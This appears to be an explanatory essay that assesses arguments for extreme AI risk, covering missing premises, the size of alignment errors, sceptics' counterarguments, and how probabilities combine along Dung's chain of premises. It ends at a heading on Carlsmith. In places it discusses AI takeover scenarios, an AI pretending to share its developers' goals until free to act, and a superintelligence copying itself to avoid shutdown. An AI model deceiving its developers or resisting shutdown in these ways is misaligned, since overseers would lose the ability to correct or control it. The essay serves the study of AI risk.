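# How rigorous an argument for extreme AI risk must be, and how to judge one with gaps

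## The dispute and the terms it uses

The case for extreme AI risk is a family of arguments that advanced artificial intelligence will probably kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research nonprofit. Opponents dispute nearly every premise. Some also object that nobody has ever set out the whole case rigorously, and they say a claim this drastic should come with an argument that other people can inspect.

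A short exchange from September 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many of these arguments first appeared, contains a blunt version of that complaint. A reader asked whether any single article presented the "AI doomer" argument. The posts they had found were scattered and mostly explored ideas, and they wanted something that at least tried to be logically sound. One user suggested Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, but someone objected that the list convinces nobody who does not already agree with Yudkowsky on 90 percent of the relevant issues. Mitchell Porter summarized the argument as saying that nobody can beat a superintelligence, that intelligence is independent of values, and that human survival depends on complex values that nobody knows how to specify. Someone else doubted that there was an argument at all, and called it something between a vibe and a prediction.

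A commenter with the username TAG drew a conclusion from this state of affairs. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. Cogent overviews of AI safety exist, but they stop short of the conclusion that AI will kill everyone with high probability.
2. Articles that do reach that conclusion exist, but they are neither rigorous nor cogent.
3. So no article is cogent and also reaches that conclusion.
4. So there are no good reasons to believe in "extreme AI doom scenarios".
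5. So one should disbelieve them.

Steps 1 to 3 report what TAG had found in the literature. Step 4 moves from what people have written to what reasons there are, and step 5 moves from a lack of reasons to an attitude, so a reader could grant the fourth step and still balk at the fifth. ("Disbelieve" is also ambiguous. It can mean holding a claim to be false, or merely declining to hold it true.)

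TAG said what was missing, using Porter's comment as an example. TAG objected that there is no evidence that "human values" are one coherent thing, or that an AI would need to have them. TAG also objected that Porter wrote of humanity handing control of the world to something non-human without explaining whether people would give the machine that control or the machine would take it.

### Chalmers's request and Bensinger's answer

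A year earlier, in 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers had made much the same request on Twitter. He asked for a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human intelligence.) Yudkowsky replied. According to Jonathan Erhardt's *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (2023), Yudkowsky kept pointing to lists of considerations while Chalmers kept asking how they fitted together. Chalmers said he could see many relevant considerations "but no clear central chain of reasoning".

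Erhardt thought that the two had partly talked past each other, and he tried to write out the chain of argument himself. He argued that most possible sets of goals are hostile to human values because resources are scarce, and those used for one goal can't be used for another. On his account, developers will give AI systems their goals by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a neural network until it scores well in training. This procedure doesn't reliably instil a particular goal, so the system will most likely end up with a hostile one. To support the claim of unreliability, Erhardt compared gradient descent with natural selection, which favoured the spreading of genes but produced creatures that want many other things. He labelled this step "argument from analogy", with a question mark, and warned that not everything in his reconstruction was deductively valid.

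Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave a different kind of answer in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). He did supply premises, but he called the argument's structure artificial because people who expect ruin, he wrote, believe it because of "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence" rather than a crisp deduction. He added that the observations that weighed most differ from person to person and are hard to draw out.

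A probabilistic update is a change in credence in response to evidence. Credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. No single piece of evidence has to settle the matter, and criminal trials often work this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, the evidence against the accused includes a witness who says he pulled the trigger, a bullet from a gun he owned, and an e-mail in which he threatened to "get" the victim. He could be innocent despite any one of these, but enough such evidence together makes guilt likely. A cumulative case is support from several separate pieces of evidence, none of which is sufficient alone.

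Having said this, Bensinger laid out an argument anyway, to give people something to take apart. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery for human-level reasoning in all the hard sciences. Unless there are breakthroughs in controlling what such systems want, or in some cases in global coordination, he takes the following as strong defaults:

- Systems that understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if they can.
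- The systems will not value human survival for its own sake.
- Developers will scale early systems up to the point where they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.

He adds that the breakthroughs very likely will not come in time, and concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. He defines "early" as within five years of a developer correctly recognising that it could build such a system within a year.

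Chalmers got the premises and conclusion he wanted, but Bensinger says they rearrange the reasons for the sake of discussion, and that the belief does not really rest on them in that form. If he is right, a search for one tight proof would fail whether or not the belief was justified. His reply still doesn't give Chalmers everything he wanted, because it is very hard to check how other people weigh evidence when they each do it differently and struggle to put it into words.

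### The basic case in three claims

The versions differ in detail but share a core, which Katja Grace (2022) reduced to three claims in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She then listed the gaps she saw in the argument, noting that someone might be able to fill them. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. Her outline concerns superhuman AI, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks.

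**Superhuman AI will probably be goal-directed.** A goal-directed system chooses actions because they bring about some outcome, and systems can be goal-directed to different degrees. Grace puts a thermostat near the weak end of the scale. Near the strong end, she imagines a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by seizing every worthwhile opportunity, even buying research and building a mining empire. She gives three reasons to expect goal-directedness. It is commercially useful, since a customer can state an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. Training may produce it even if nobody intends it. And a system with somewhat inconsistent goals may have reason to make itself more consistent, and so more strongly goal-directed.

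**The goals will probably be bad,** about as bad by human standards as an empty universe. This claim is about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Grace's outline includes the worries that nobody knows how to give a powerful system any specific goal, and that harmful goals can look fine for a while. For example, an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue might earn the company a lot of money before it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that wreck society.

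The usual explanation of why a machine with a merely odd goal would be deadly is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would seek the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard formulation in his book *Superintelligence*. Almost any project goes better if the agent pursuing it continues to exist and has more resources. Grace illustrates the resulting conflict with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle for red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they compete for it. Bensinger applies the same reasoning to humanity. People consume resources, their bodies are made of resources, and they might interfere. Under most goals that give human welfare no weight, a machine would therefore have reason to get rid of people if it could do so easily and reliably,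 even if it hated no one.

**Such systems will be able to overpower humanity.** Grace describes two ways this could happen, either of which would be enough. AI could win quickly, through superior technology and strategy or by repeatedly improving itself. Or it could win slowly, because more intelligent systems would on average gain more power and resources than people do, until people had little left.

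The case needs all three claims to hold. It fails if AI systems have terrible goals but no means of acting on them, or if they are immensely capable but pursue no goals. The strength of the conclusion depends on how probable each claim is, and writers who use nearly the same outline disagree about this. In a later statement of the three claims, AI Impacts judged that each had substantial probability, but it concluded only that the overall probability of disaster was "non-negligible" and called the matter a quantitative question. Bensinger writes "very likely" and "strong default" instead of "substantial", and concludes that death is nearly certain. Much of the disagreement between a moderate overview and an extreme one is therefore about how strong the premises are, which an outline alone cannot settle.

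### Valid, cogent, rigorous and complete

The reader on LessWrong asked for something logically sound. TAG complained of a lack of rigour and cogency, which is a different standard.

Suppose someone argues that the bakery is closed today because it closes every Monday and today is Monday. This argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. A valid argument can still have false premises. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a valid argument that toasters are time-travel devices, from the premises that all toasters are made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device. A valid argument with true premises is called sound. Taken strictly, the LessWrong reader's request was for a sound argument. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If today is Tuesday, for example, the bakery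 may be closed because the baker is ill.

Now suppose the speaker knows nothing about opening hours, but at ten in the morning the shutters are down, the lights are off and there is no smell of bread. It doesn't strictly follow that the bakery is closed for the day, since the baker may have overslept, but most people would go to another shop. The argument is cogent, meaning that it is clear and gives good reason to accept its conclusion, without claiming to prove it. Logicians use the word in slightly different ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* describes a cogent argument as one whose premises are true and make the conclusion likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many textbooks require premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.

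To make the argument rigorous, the speaker would have to define "closed" (whether it means that the door is locked or that nobody is selling bread), state every premise, including that a baker at work would have the lights on, and justify each step. A complete version would state and support every needed premise and also answer the serious alternatives, such as a power cut or a side entrance that is open during repairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar requirement from the logician Ralph Johnson, who holds that premises offered for a conclusion become an argument in the full sense only once the arguer has dealt with objections and rival positions.

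Hardly anyone argues about bakeries this way, because everyday arguments usually leave out premises that everyone present would grant. An argument can easily be cogent without being complete. This distinction matters for step 2 of TAG's inference, which is that the articles predicting doom lack both rigour and cogency. An article that lacks rigour leaves work undone, but a lack of cogency is much more serious because it means the article gives no good reason for its conclusion.

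### Two senses of "extreme"

People call a view about AI extreme either because it concerns an extreme outcome or because it expresses great confidence that such an outcome is coming. In this report, an extreme outcome is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The extreme conclusion is the claim that an extreme outcome is very likely. A moderate conclusion gives the same outcome a real but not dominant probability, such as 5 or 10 percent.

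A 5 percent credence in human extinction is extreme in the first sense, because it concerns the death of everyone, but moderate in the second, because the person who holds it thinks survival is 19 times as likely. Similarly, a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation carries a 5 percent risk of death is describing the worst possible result but not predicting it.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to something like human extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the next round, with answers from December 2024, the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25 percent or more. The question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and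 only about one in ten of those invited responded. The answers are also judgments about something without precedent, so they are weaker evidence of what will happen than of what the respondents believe.

People who fear the same outcome differ widely in how confident they are. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and also that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* sets his remark beside the position of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who hold that if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. Their claim is conditional, which complicates the comparison. Someone could be nearly certain of it and still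 put the overall chance of extinction at 5 percent, because they expect governments to stop anyone from building such AI.

There is also no sharp border between moderate and extreme conclusions. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent, others called the risk low, and a further group thought too little was known to give an estimate. One participant in the LessWrong thread, after about two years spent mostly on the arguments, was at roughly 50 percent with wide uncertainty, which is well above a moderate conclusion but hardly a prediction of doom.

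TAG uses both senses. Steps 1 and 2 concern the claim that AI will kill everyone "with high probability", whereas steps 4 and 5 concern an outcome, "extreme AI doom scenarios". Read literally, the last step implies that readers should dismiss a possibility that is treated as serious in moderate overviews, such as the one by AI Impacts. The more charitable reading is that TAG meant the high probability throughout. In that case, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent already disbelieves the claim TAG says to disbelieve, and can still worry about extinction.

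## What counts as a gap in an argument

An argument has a gap where the stated reasons are not yet enough to support the next claim. When Grace listed the gaps she saw in the basic case, she warned that a gap is "not necessarily unfillable". Someone may have filled it in writing she hadn't read, or she might expect an answer to exist without knowing what it is. A gap therefore shows that the argument is incomplete as written. The conclusion may still be true, and someone who knows more may be able to complete the argument.

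Adding the premise "if P, then C" makes any argument from premises P to conclusion C valid, but it only moves the gap from the inference into the new premise. For example, "Companies are spending heavily on AI, so humanity will go extinct" becomes valid once someone adds that heavy spending on AI would lead to human extinction, but nobody who doubted the original argument would accept that addition. To fill the gap, a writer has to supply something that readers have reason to believe before they believe the conclusion.

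Arguments about AI contain at least six kinds of gap: an unstated premise, a term that changes meaning between steps, a force that exists but may be too weak, a stated premise with no support, an overlooked alternative, and a step from serious harm to extinction.

### Missing premises and shifting terms

Introductions to AI risk often argue that humans came to dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so something even more intelligent would dominate humans. Grace points out that this follows only if human power came from the intelligence of individuals, and she thinks it mostly didn't. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an American of average intelligence today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is better off because other people made discoveries, passed them on, and built institutions that let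 millions of strangers coordinate. On this view, a machine somewhat smarter than one person would be far less powerful than a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help.

She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. If so, a different premise could support the same conclusion, but somebody would have to state and defend it. The basic case also depends on AI systems caring about the distant future, which its defenders don't always mention. For example, a person absorbed in a timed chess game has no reason to stop and gather resources to play better chess later. One possible answer is that only some systems need to have long-term goals, because those systems would still be gathering resources decades later.

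A shifting term is harder to spot, since every step can look fine by itself. Grace suspects that "goal-directed" shifts in this way. The basic case first gives reasons to expect goal-directed systems, such as the fact that customers will pay for them. It then treats goal-directed systems with slightly wrong goals as deadly. For that second claim, she says, the system has to be something like a utility maximiser, which always takes the action that does best by one consistent measure of how good outcomes are, given its beliefs about the world. A system like that has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, potentially every resource there is. (She allows for exceptions, such as a maximiser whose goal is easy to satisfy.)

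No physical machine can maximise utility perfectly, because the computation is intractable. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser, including humans. Her objection concerns "weak pseudo-agents", which make some outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. She imagines a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when its body is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably and its owner might be happy with it, but it would not tend to find strange new ways to tidy. So customers' demand for systems that reliably achieve goals does not show that anyone will build systems that look for new ways to achieve them, which is the dangerous kind of goal-directedness.

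Someone could fill this gap by showing that weak pseudo-agents tend to turn into strong ones. One attempt starts from the idea that an AI would reach superintelligence by rewriting itself many times. It would keep fixing inconsistencies in its preferences until it found none worth fixing, and by then it would be close to a maximiser. Grace agrees that inconsistency creates some pressure to change, but she doubts that the changes must bring an AI close to being a maximiser. Suppose an entity prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the inconsistency between oranges and pears and starts valuing them equally, but its preferences still run in a circle. She guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones, though she isn't sure.

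The attempt also depends on how superintelligence comes about. If it comes from companies building successive models for sale, rather than from a system rewriting itself, buyers' preference for predictable products will shape those models, and a pressure towards consistency that works through self-rewriting will matter less. So two people can disagree about this gap because they expect different routes to superintelligence, even if they agree on what "goal-directed" means.

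### Forces and errors of unknown size

Grace says that even if every reason to expect goal-directedness is sound, each describes a force of some finite strength. Nobody can say whether that force is strong enough without some idea of how fast a given system would become more coherent and how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster. The idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, which improves AI further, has the same problem. Technology already helps to improve technology, and a feedback loop can run at almost any speed, so a confident prediction of doom needs evidence that this one would run fast.

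Instrumental convergence has the same weakness. Grace concedes that if she could take over the universe effortlessly, it would help with her romantic life. But taking over the universe is extremely hard, so it isn't worth considering for this or nearly any other human goal. AI systems might find it easier, but the argument works only if they find it so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the best one available. The fact that power is useful for most goals doesn't establish that.

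Alignment, the attempt to give AI the goals its developers intend, raises a similar question about the size of an error. Grace accepts that training will not copy human values exactly. But people's values also differ from one another, and one person might arrive at different values depending on how they happened to reflect. Human values therefore cover a range, and if an AI's values fell within it, the AI's control of the future would be no worse in expectation than control by some other human.

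Grace uses *d* for the distance between human-like goals and the goals that an AI trained to have them ends up with. If *t* is the largest distance that people could tolerate, disaster requires *d* > *t*, but an argument that alignment will be imperfect shows only that *d* > 0. Nobody knows the value of *t*. It may also vary with the direction of the error, and Grace notes that it could be zero in some directions.

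Yudkowsky has argued that *t* is tiny because value is "fragile". If someone wrote down everything humans care about but left out boredom, the best future according to that list might consist of one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that this example omits a component of value entirely, and machine learning doesn't tend to make that sort of mistake. Image generators trained on photographs, for example, almost never leave the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory might.

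I don't think the comparison with faces settles much.

People judge an image generator by its typical pictures, but a powerful planner searches for the outcome that scores highest, and a hard enough search is likely to find one where the learned values are wrong. Grace herself notes that *d* could also be large if training produced a system with quite different goals that understands its situation and pretends to share the intended goals until it is free to act. Its real goals could then be almost anything.

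### Unsupported premises and missing alternatives

One explicit premise of the basic case is that the more intelligent party gradually ends up with the power and resources. But Grace knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence eventually beats advantages in money, allies, legal rights or trustworthiness. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far from domination.

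These comparisons are weak evidence about superintelligence, because people may differ far less from each other than from a machine. She answers that human abilities vary more than this suggests. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level only in 1997. That supports her answer a little, but it is still weak evidence about a system far beyond the best human.

An argument can also overlook an alternative. People tend to compare advanced AI agents with unaided humans, but those humans would have advanced tools. Grace writes that an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator. If people with tools nearly keep up, AI agents will gain power more slowly, and people will have more time to respond.

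She also gives reasons why this alternative might fail. Equivalent tools might not exist if training keeps producing agents whether or not anyone wants them. An agent that knows the final goal may make better choices at every stage of a task. Using a tool is also clumsier than using one's own mind, although having to fetch a calculator matters less for a large financial decision than for buying groceries.

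### From serious harm to extinction

An argument that establishes that AI will cause a terrible disaster still has to show why nobody would survive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat this as a separate claim that needs its own support. A financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would leave people scattered across the world in different circumstances, and some of them might adapt. The full path to extinction therefore has several stages: AI causes harm, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and attempts to preserve or rebuild what is left also fail. Evidence for one stage does not automatically support the next.

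Permanent loss of control requires different steps from extinction. People must transfer authority to AI systems and lose influence until they have no realistic way to recover it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone isn't enough, since people may keep the right to replace the system. An argument that doesn't establish extinction could still establish this second extreme outcome, but its author needs to say which outcome the steps are meant to lead to.

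Bensinger tries to support the step to extinction by describing a system whose goal is to kill everyone. Scattered groups of people are more likely to survive a single disaster than an adversary that keeps looking for them. His argument then depends more on his premises about the system's goals and capabilities.

### Worlds in which the gaps matter

After each gap, Grace briefly describes what the world might look like if the gap matters. In the description for the gap about goal-directedness, AI systems trade shares, make films, direct traffic and try to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they behave like someone doing a job, and none of them builds nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains. In another description, an AI tries to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. Everyone buys huge amounts of stuff and people wonder whether it is too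 much, but killing all humans never looks like the best strategy.

Describing these worlds makes an objection easier to judge. If a critic can't describe any plausible world in which a premise fails, the objection is probably weak. Readers can also compare a described world with later events. In one of the 2022 worlds, demand is mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E that turn inputs into outputs, and companies easily avoid building agents. Developers have since built agents on purpose, so that world now looks less likely.

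In the comments on her post, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, proposed also asking whether each world is existentially secure, meaning that the risk of catastrophe is low and will stay low, and if not, what stands in the way. He suggested that collecting the obstacles from all the worlds might persuade a reader that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. His own estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 80 percent.

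Some of the worlds do look unsafe on this test. In one, AI systems have no votes or property, but they speak very persuasively and claim to be an oppressed minority, and there is a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power. In another, Grace says that AI systems might take power in the long run. Dai is right that a world can escape one route to disaster without being safe. But his exercise is a new argument, and each obstacle on the list needs its own support. Another commenter objected that the obstacles are not separate problems, because the answers to a few underlying questions, such as how fast AI improves, largely settle them together.

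Grace thought enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions for AI risk to be a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone would come to think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

### Gaps and counterarguments

Suppose a friend says that a restaurant will be full tonight because it's Friday. Replying that plenty of restaurants are quiet on Fridays exposes a gap in the argument, because it takes away a reason to expect a full restaurant without giving any reason to expect an empty one. Replying that the restaurant has just offered a table for eight is a counterargument, because it supports the opposite conclusion.

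Grace put "counterarguments" in her title, but her list includes both gaps and counterarguments. The worry that "goal-directed" has two meanings exposes a gap. She also remarks that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. This is a modest counterargument, since it gives companies a reason to avoid strongly goal-directed AI. A defender can answer a gap by supplying what is missing, and the argument is then as good as it first seemed. A counterargument still counts against the conclusion after the defender has filled every gap, so the defender has to rebut or outweigh it.

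We can show that an argument has a gap, without finding where it is, by applying the same reasoning to a case where few people accept the conclusion. Grace does this by rewriting the basic case for AI risk with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare, and they can do things far beyond any individual's ability. The same reasoning implies that corporations will take the future away from humanity, yet few people regard them as an existential threat. The original argument must therefore rely on an unstated difference between corporations and AI.

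Such differences are easy to find. Corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, quarrel with other departments or talk to journalists. Corporations may also be less intelligent or less coherent than advanced AI would be. She accepts that differences like these could repair the argument if its defenders included them. This repair looks easier than most others on her list.

### The gaps in Porter's summary

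TAG alleged three gaps in Mitchell Porter's comment during their exchange on *james oofou's shortform*, a page of short LessWrong posts.

TAG's doubt that human values are one coherent thing is a limited problem for the argument, because a weaker premise is enough. Nearly all humans reject some outcomes, including their own extinction, even if they disagree about others. The argument needs a reason to think that badly specified goals would lead to one of those outcomes. TAG's doubt that an AI would need human values is more serious. An AI that did narrow tasks, or followed instructions and accepted correction, might be safe without having human values at all. Porter didn't discuss that alternative. To fill the gap, he would have to explain why developers would not build such systems, or why the systems would not stay narrow or obedient.

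TAG also asked how a superintelligence would get control of the world. Porter's argument could work whether people give control away or the machine takes it, but the two routes need different evidence, and a reader may find one absurd and the other quite likely. If the machine takes control, Porter needs a reason why it would try, as well as his premise that nobody can beat a superintelligence. If people give it control, he needs to explain why they would delegate so much and why they couldn't reverse the decision.

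TAG's remaining complaint was that current generative AI could not directly affect anything. This was a reasonable complaint about a chatbot, although programmers in 2024 could already connect a language model to other software. Since then, AI agents that run programs, edit files and use websites have made the objection outdated. They fill the gap between producing text and acting on computers, but a large gap remains between acting on computers and controlling the world.

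TAG's choice of example is odd. Porter wrote that creating superintelligent AI is an enormous gamble, and that this was "clearer than doom". A gamble can be reckless without being likely to fail, so the gaps in his comment are in an argument for a weaker claim than the extreme conclusion.

### Gaps in the sceptics' arguments

Critics rarely number their premises either. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed that scepticism about existential risk mostly appears in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces. They took three popular lines of thought, wrote out the steps in each, and looked for weaknesses.

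The Distraction Argument starts from the premises that talking about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. It adds that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of these premises. Funding for generative AI had grown to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry about existential risk. California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which fits poorly with the claim about politicians. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some distraction was possible. But the argument is about where attention should go, so even if it is entirely correct,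 AI could still kill everyone.

The Argument from Human Frailty begins with the premise that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as ignorance, recklessness and selfishness. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and people already have other reasons to reduce them. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues offer a possible counterexample, in which several groups of researchers each act sensibly but their results are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if frailty includes that, every harm from technology involves it and the premise becomes trivial. Studying superintelligence may then be part of overcoming frailty. The argument works only if "frailty" has a broad sense in the premise, to cover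 cases like this one, and a narrow sense in the conclusion, to exclude the study of superintelligence.

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument holds that humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. People could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker sums this up by saying that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues point out that this first chance depends on two unstated assumptions, that people will recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and that they will cooperate to prevent it. They cite as evidence against cooperation that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in 2023. One refusal doesn't show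 that laboratories would never stop, but people can clearly have a chance to intervene and not take it.

Their answer to the later checkpoints also has a gap. They reason that a superintelligence would by definition far exceed humans at planning and persuasion, so it could probably acquire resources without human help, get weapons by hacking, and copy itself to avoid shutdown. But the definition covers only mental abilities, which don't guarantee that a system could keep power stations and chip factories running without people. Grace's doubts about the step from intelligence to power apply here too.

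Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the three arguments fail to give compelling reasons for setting existential risk aside. This removes some support for scepticism, just as Grace's list removes some support for expecting doom. It does not show that doom is likely, and sceptics may have better arguments than these popular ones. If gaps alone justified disbelief, a reader of both works would have to reject both the claim that AI is extremely dangerous and the claim that its dangers can safely wait.

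### Charity and its limit

Anyone who writes out another person's argument has to decide how to fill its gaps. People usually follow the principle of charity, which means interpreting the argument in the strongest form its words reasonably allow. This is fairer to the person who made the argument, and people learn little about AI from refuting a careless sentence.

If a charitable reader adds enough premises to an argument, the repaired version may be one that can no longer be attributed to the person who first made it. Swoboda and colleagues say that they aim at a plausible reconstruction and do not attribute the premises to particular people, and they acknowledge that they may have missed the nuances of what individual critics think. One source for the checkpoints argument is a 2016 remark by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that humans would surely notice an AI causing their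 extinction and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

So whether an author gave good reasons is a separate question from whether good reasons exist. If someone repairs Porter's comment with evidence from later AI agents, the result may be a better argument, but it doesn't show that Porter made that argument in 2024. Nor is Porter responsible if the added premise turns out to be false.

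Repairing a gap can also weaken the conclusion. In response to Grace's point about imperfect values, a charitable reader might replace the claim that any misalignment in a superintelligence would be fatal with the claim that some degree of misalignment would be fatal and nobody can rule out that degree. The new premise is far easier to defend, but it supports only a real chance of disaster. If a writer adopts it and still concludes that disaster is very likely, the argument has a gap again.

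## How doubt adds up along a chain of premises

An argument can have no gaps and still leave readers unsure of its conclusion. If the argument is valid, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, but few people simply accept or reject premises about the future of AI. Most people doubt each premise a little, and those doubts add up to greater doubt about the conclusion.

### From uncertain premises to a lower bound

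A valid argument's conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises all being true together. It may be more probable, since it could also be true for some other reason.

The philosopher Ernest Adams described the same relation in terms of uncertainty, meaning 1 minus a claim's probability. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is never more than the premises' separate chances of being false added together.

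If five premises each have a probability of 0.9, each has an uncertainty of 0.1, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.5 and its probability is at least 0.5. The worst case is when no two premises ever fail together. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of some doesn't change the probability of the others, all five hold with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If they all fail in the same situations, all five hold with probability 0.9. With ten such premises, Adams's lower bound on the conclusion's probability falls to zero, although ten independent premises would still all hold with probability of about 0.35.

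So to get an exact figure, a reader needs to know how the premises are related. The product rule takes care of this. For two premises it is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A),

where P(B|A) is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. A third premise adds another factor, P(C|A and B), and so on. Each premise gets its probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold.

If a traveller needs three connecting trains, each on time on 80 percent of days, and their delays are independent, the chance that all three are on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. But if nearly all the delays come from snow that holds up all three trains, then when the first is on time, the other two almost certainly will be too. The chance that all three are on time is then close to 80 percent, because the second and third factors should be nearly 1 instead of 0.8.

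### Dung's five premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung published an argument in 2024 that suits this treatment. He thought that warnings about extreme risks from AI usually came without systematic arguments, so he wrote one out in numbered premises and invited readers to put their own probabilities on them. To disempower humanity permanently, in his sense, is to leave it unable ever again to determine its own future, and extinction counts. Slightly shortened, the premises are:

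1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version of it.
4. If someone builds a misaligned version, some misaligned version will try to disempower humanity.
5. If a misaligned AI that is capable of disempowering humanity tries to do so, it will succeed.

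It follows that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung supports the first premise mainly by noting that language models have kept gaining abilities as developers made them larger. For the second, he cites incentives and the difficulty of coordinating to hold back. He bases the third on the technical difficulty of alignment and the number of actors who might build powerful AI, and the fourth on instrumental convergence.

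The fifth premise is almost true by definition, because Dung counts an AI as capable of something only if it would succeed if it tried. The premise therefore adds almost no doubt, but the same definition makes premise 1 harder to establish. An AI with only a good chance of defeating humanity doesn't satisfy premise 1.

Suppose a reader gives the first premise a probability of 0.8, and gives each later premise 0.8 if the earlier ones hold. The conclusion then has a probability of at least 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If the reader accepts the fifth premise as a matter of definition, the figure is 41 percent. So a reader can find every premise likely without being committed to thinking that the conclusion is more likely than not, and a writer who shows only that each premise is plausible has not established the extreme conclusion. For the argument to guarantee a 90 percent probability, each of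 the five premises would need about 98 percent.

It is easy to make a mistake when putting numbers on premises that begin with "if". In elementary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true, which logicians call the material conditional. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. Nobody builds powerful AI in 50 of them. Someone does in the other 50, and a misaligned version appears in 20 of those but not in the remaining 30. Let A be "someone builds powerful AI" and B be "someone builds a misaligned version". Then P(A) is 0.5, P(B|A) is 20 out of 50, or 0.4, and P(A and B) is 0.2.

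But the material conditional "if A then B" is true in 70 of the futures, because it is automatically true in the 50 without powerful AI. A reader who gives the premise 0.7 for this reason and then multiplies by 0.5 gets 0.35, nearly twice the right answer of 0.2. Adams's bound still works here, because the uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.3 add up to 0.8, which leaves exactly 0.2.

To multiply the probabilities safely, the reader has to ask how likely powerful AI is to be misaligned, supposing that someone has built it. This matters for Dung's argument because premises 2 to 5 are all conditionals. Read as material conditionals, they are true whenever their "if" part is false. So someone who was almost sure that humanity could never build such AI could call all four very probable while thinking that alignment was easy.

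### Carlsmith's six premises

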